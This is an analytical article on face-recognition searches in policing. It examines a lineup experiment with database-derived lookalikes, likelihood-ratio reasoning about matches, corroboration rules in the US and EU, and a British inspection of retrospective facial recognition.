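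### The Notre Dame lineup experiment

Until recently there was little research on what happens when a face search supplies the suspect in a lineup. In a July 2026 study, Argueta and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology tested this with 104 students as witnesses and 622 lineups.

The researchers used arrest photographs of Black men. For each of eight target men, they searched databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images with the ArcFace matcher, excluded the target's own photographs, and used the highest-ranked stranger from each database as an innocent suspect. Each lineup contained either the target or one of these strangers, plus five fillers (other men known to be innocent). The fillers were moderately similar to the target, ranking 21st to 25th among the remaining candidates in the database of 5,000.

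A student learned a target's face by studying one photograph of him and then sorting eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other men. The student had to sort them correctly before continuing. After a short break, the student saw six lineup photographs one at a time and could choose one man or nobody. The lineup instructions were adapted from those used by police in Portland, Oregon.

| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
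|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target himself | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In the last three rows, the right answer was always "nobody". Students gave that answer in nearly 60% of lineups with a lookalike from the smallest database, but in only 37.5% of those with a lookalike from the largest. They picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often when he came from the largest database as when he came from the smallest.

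In the bottom row, the lookalike received 20.2% of choices, while each filler received about 8.5% on average. A lineup is supposed to protect an innocent suspect by making him one of six plausible faces. Here the search had made the lookalike stand out, although nobody had given the students a hint. With the smallest database, the students chose him only slightly more often than an average filler.

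The results probably reflect a real effect, but they do not measure its size well. All the witnesses were students, and all the faces were of men from one demographic group. Only six of the eight targets appeared in the lineups for the largest database, so the 20.2% depends on six lookalikes, and one or two unusually convincing ones could account for much of the increase. The significance tests also count lineups rather than faces, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

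Increasing the database from 500 to 5,000 images hardly changed the students' choices, but increasing it from 5,000 to 24,000 more than doubled the wrong ones. With that second increase, the software's average similarity score also jumped from 0.25 to 0.41. The largest database came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two, so a difference between the releases may explain part of the jump.

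Real databases are far larger than those in the experiment. The one police searched in Williams's case had about 2,000 times as many images as the largest tested, though only some showed people of his sex, race and age. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger at that scale, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Real witnesses could be less or more reliable than the students. The students had just handled several clear photographs of the target, whereas a victim may have glimpsed a frightening stranger weeks earlier. But a real witness who knows that a choice could send someone to prison may be more careful than a student, who loses nothing by guessing. Many students seemed to rely on hairstyle, one of the features the Fargo detective cited, but the researchers observed this only informally.

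### Whether the witnesses became more confident

Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger databases make witnesses more likely to make mistakes and more confident in them. The evidence on confidence is mixed. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who chose someone rated their confidence at 5.80 on average for the database of 500 images, 5.44 for 5,000 and 6.18 for 24,000. The difference between the two larger databases was statistically significant, but the difference between the smallest and the largest was not.

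The averages also include students who chose a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalike alone. In the lineups for the largest database, about two-thirds of the students who chose anyone chose a filler. When the target was present, average confidence was 7.46, so a confident choice did carry some information. But it was far from a guarantee, as the "100% sure" witness's mistake in the Dillon case shows.

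### What the choice is worth

The share of students who chose the right man, divided by the share who chose the lookalike, is a rough likelihood ratio for the choice. The ratio is 6.7 for the database of 500 images and 2.7 for the database of 24,000. Sampling error alone means the second ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 4.

At a threshold of 0.80, a match from Cognitec's software had a 27% chance of being correct, assuming that one search in a hundred is for someone in the database. If a witness then picks the suspect from a lineup, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises the chance to 50%. An officer who assumed that the lineup was as informative as one with a suspect from the smallest database would put the chance at 71%. If the witness does not pick the suspect, the chance falls to about 17%, so a warrant application should mention a failed lineup.

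Raising the chance from 27% to 95% takes further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 51. A second witness would raise it only to 73%, even if the two witnesses' errors were independent. The errors would not be independent, because a lookalike who fools one witness is likely to fool another.

Location records can be much stronger evidence. Suppose police check a suspect's phone records after a shop robbery. If he is the robber, there is an 80% chance that the records place his phone near the shop at the time. If he is an innocent lookalike, the chance is 0.5%. Finding the phone near the shop therefore has a likelihood ratio of 160 and raises the probability that he is the robber from 27% to 98%. If the phone was not there, that probability falls to 7% rather than zero, because robbers can leave their phones at home.

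The value of such a record depends on who else would have one. If every candidate lives in the same small town and one innocent candidate in 20 would have been near the shop, the ratio is only 16 and the chance rises to about 86%. For the same reason, a local address adds little when police search a database of local offenders, but an out-of-state address should make them more cautious.

The most useful check is often one that can rule the suspect out. Woodruff's pregnancy almost ruled her out, and police needed no special technology to notice it. Dillon's scar and the distance to his home were also reasons to doubt the match. Before an arrest, police can also ask an employer about shifts or look for distinctive tattoos, although asking other people about a suspect who is probably innocent can do harm. Phone and bank records are more intrusive, and a weak match alone should not entitle police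 to them.

Strictly requiring independent evidence may let some offenders go free, because in some crimes the picture is all the police have. Victims may reasonably object to this, but a lack of other evidence does not make a weak match more reliable. The police can still keep the lead on file, look for other footage, or search again when they get a better picture. An exception is easier to justify when someone is in immediate danger, but even then the danger justifies finding the suspect quickly and checking who they are, not charging them.

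### Laws and rulings on corroboration

Detroit has some of the clearest rules. Under its June 2024 settlement with Williams, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. The city agreed to train officers and audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

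Since 2026, Indiana law has barred police from holding a lineup with a suspect they identified through face recognition unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The American Psychological Association's guidelines also recommend that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before a lineup. Argueta and colleagues think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

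Both rules address the problem the experiment exposed, because they stop police from using a lineup to make a resemblance look like confirmation. But Indiana's wording is weak, since "other evidence" could include a detective's own comparison of the photographs or a description that fits thousands of people. A lineup rule also would not have helped the Tennessee woman if police never held a lineup in her case. Courts or police guidance should specify that the other evidence must not depend on the suspect's appearance in the photographs that led to the match.

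In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his 2024 arrest to proceed. The suit alleges that a detective in the city of Florence relied solely on face recognition to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. As in the Fargo case, the arrested person had to supply the location evidence.

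Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the case and found that, at this stage, the detective was not entitled to qualified immunity, which often protects officials from being sued personally. He also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

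The ruling gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence and to tell judges how they found a suspect. But other courts do not have to follow it, and it does not settle what counts as corroboration. A detective whose witness picked the suspect from a lineup could argue that he had more than "nothing". The police in Florence and in Dillon's case already had a policy that a match was only a lead, so the policy alone is not enough. Fargo also faces a lawsuit, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

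Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a system to identify people remotely from biometric data may not act on an identification unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

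| Rule | Requires evidence other than the face? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement | Yes, before a lineup or an arrest | Binds only one city's police |
| Indiana law | Yes, before a lineup | Does not say how strong or independent it must be |
| Kentucky ruling | Yes, before an arrest | Leaves "corroboration" undefined |
| EU two-person rule | No | Both people may compare the same photographs |

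The EU rule improves the comparison of faces but adds no evidence independent of it. The Act separately bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a retrospective search. That provision is closer to the American rules, though it too depends on what police may count as additional evidence.

### What British inspectors found

British police have the same rule in their guidance and rely on a trained operator and an investigating officer to apply it. After the National Physical Laboratory found that the software was biased, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how forces used it.

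The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes these findings.

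This is more serious than an officer misjudging a difficult pair of faces, because an investigator who believes that a match is evidence has no reason to look for other evidence, and the safeguard fails before anyone weighs the case. Pete Fussey, the former police adviser who had criticised the chiefs' choice of threshold, said that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement. Ben Russell, the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead on face recognition, said policing remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

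The inspectors' figures also show how many searches produce possible matches for officers to check. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. That is about 216,000 searches.

Most of those searches may have returned only wrong faces. Judging by the police chiefs' figures from 2024, at most about 15% of searches were for someone in the database, if police photographs resembled the laboratory's. If that still holds, at least 59% of the year's searches, or about 170,000, returned only wrong faces. Reviewers who rejected 99% of these results would still pass on about 1,700.

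### What a count of wrongful arrests can miss

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, which is still the police's best evidence that review works. Wilding and Boffey report that, according to the Home Office, humans are involved at every step and trained officers carefully review results before taking further action.

This record deserves some weight. If a false match had put someone in a British jail for months, as happened to the Tennessee woman in America, the case would probably have become public by now. The inspectors also said that heavy reliance on matches was limited to a small number of cases. The two human checks may well catch nearly all the errors that would otherwise lead to the worst outcomes.

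The count is much weaker evidence about lesser harms, since it leaves out people whom officers questioned or investigated without arresting them. It may also leave out innocent people who were arrested. British police need only reasonable suspicion to arrest someone, so a force that believes its officers had it may not call the arrest wrongful, even after learning that the person was innocent.

Poor records make such mistakes harder to trace. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said police were failing to log their use of face recognition, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Local Government Lawyer reported that the data protection regulator's audits of a sample of forces also found that compliance was inconsistent and records needed to be clearer. If a case file does not mention the search, a custody sergeant who releases an innocent man has no reason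 to report a face recognition error.

The rule of three also cannot turn zero reported errors into an upper bound on the error rate, because it assumes that someone checked every case and would have recognised an error. The forces reported only mistakes that had come to their attention. A useful audit would start with a random sample of the candidates that operators passed to investigators. It would record what officers did to each person, what evidence they had apart from the face, when they obtained it, and whether the person was the one in the picture.
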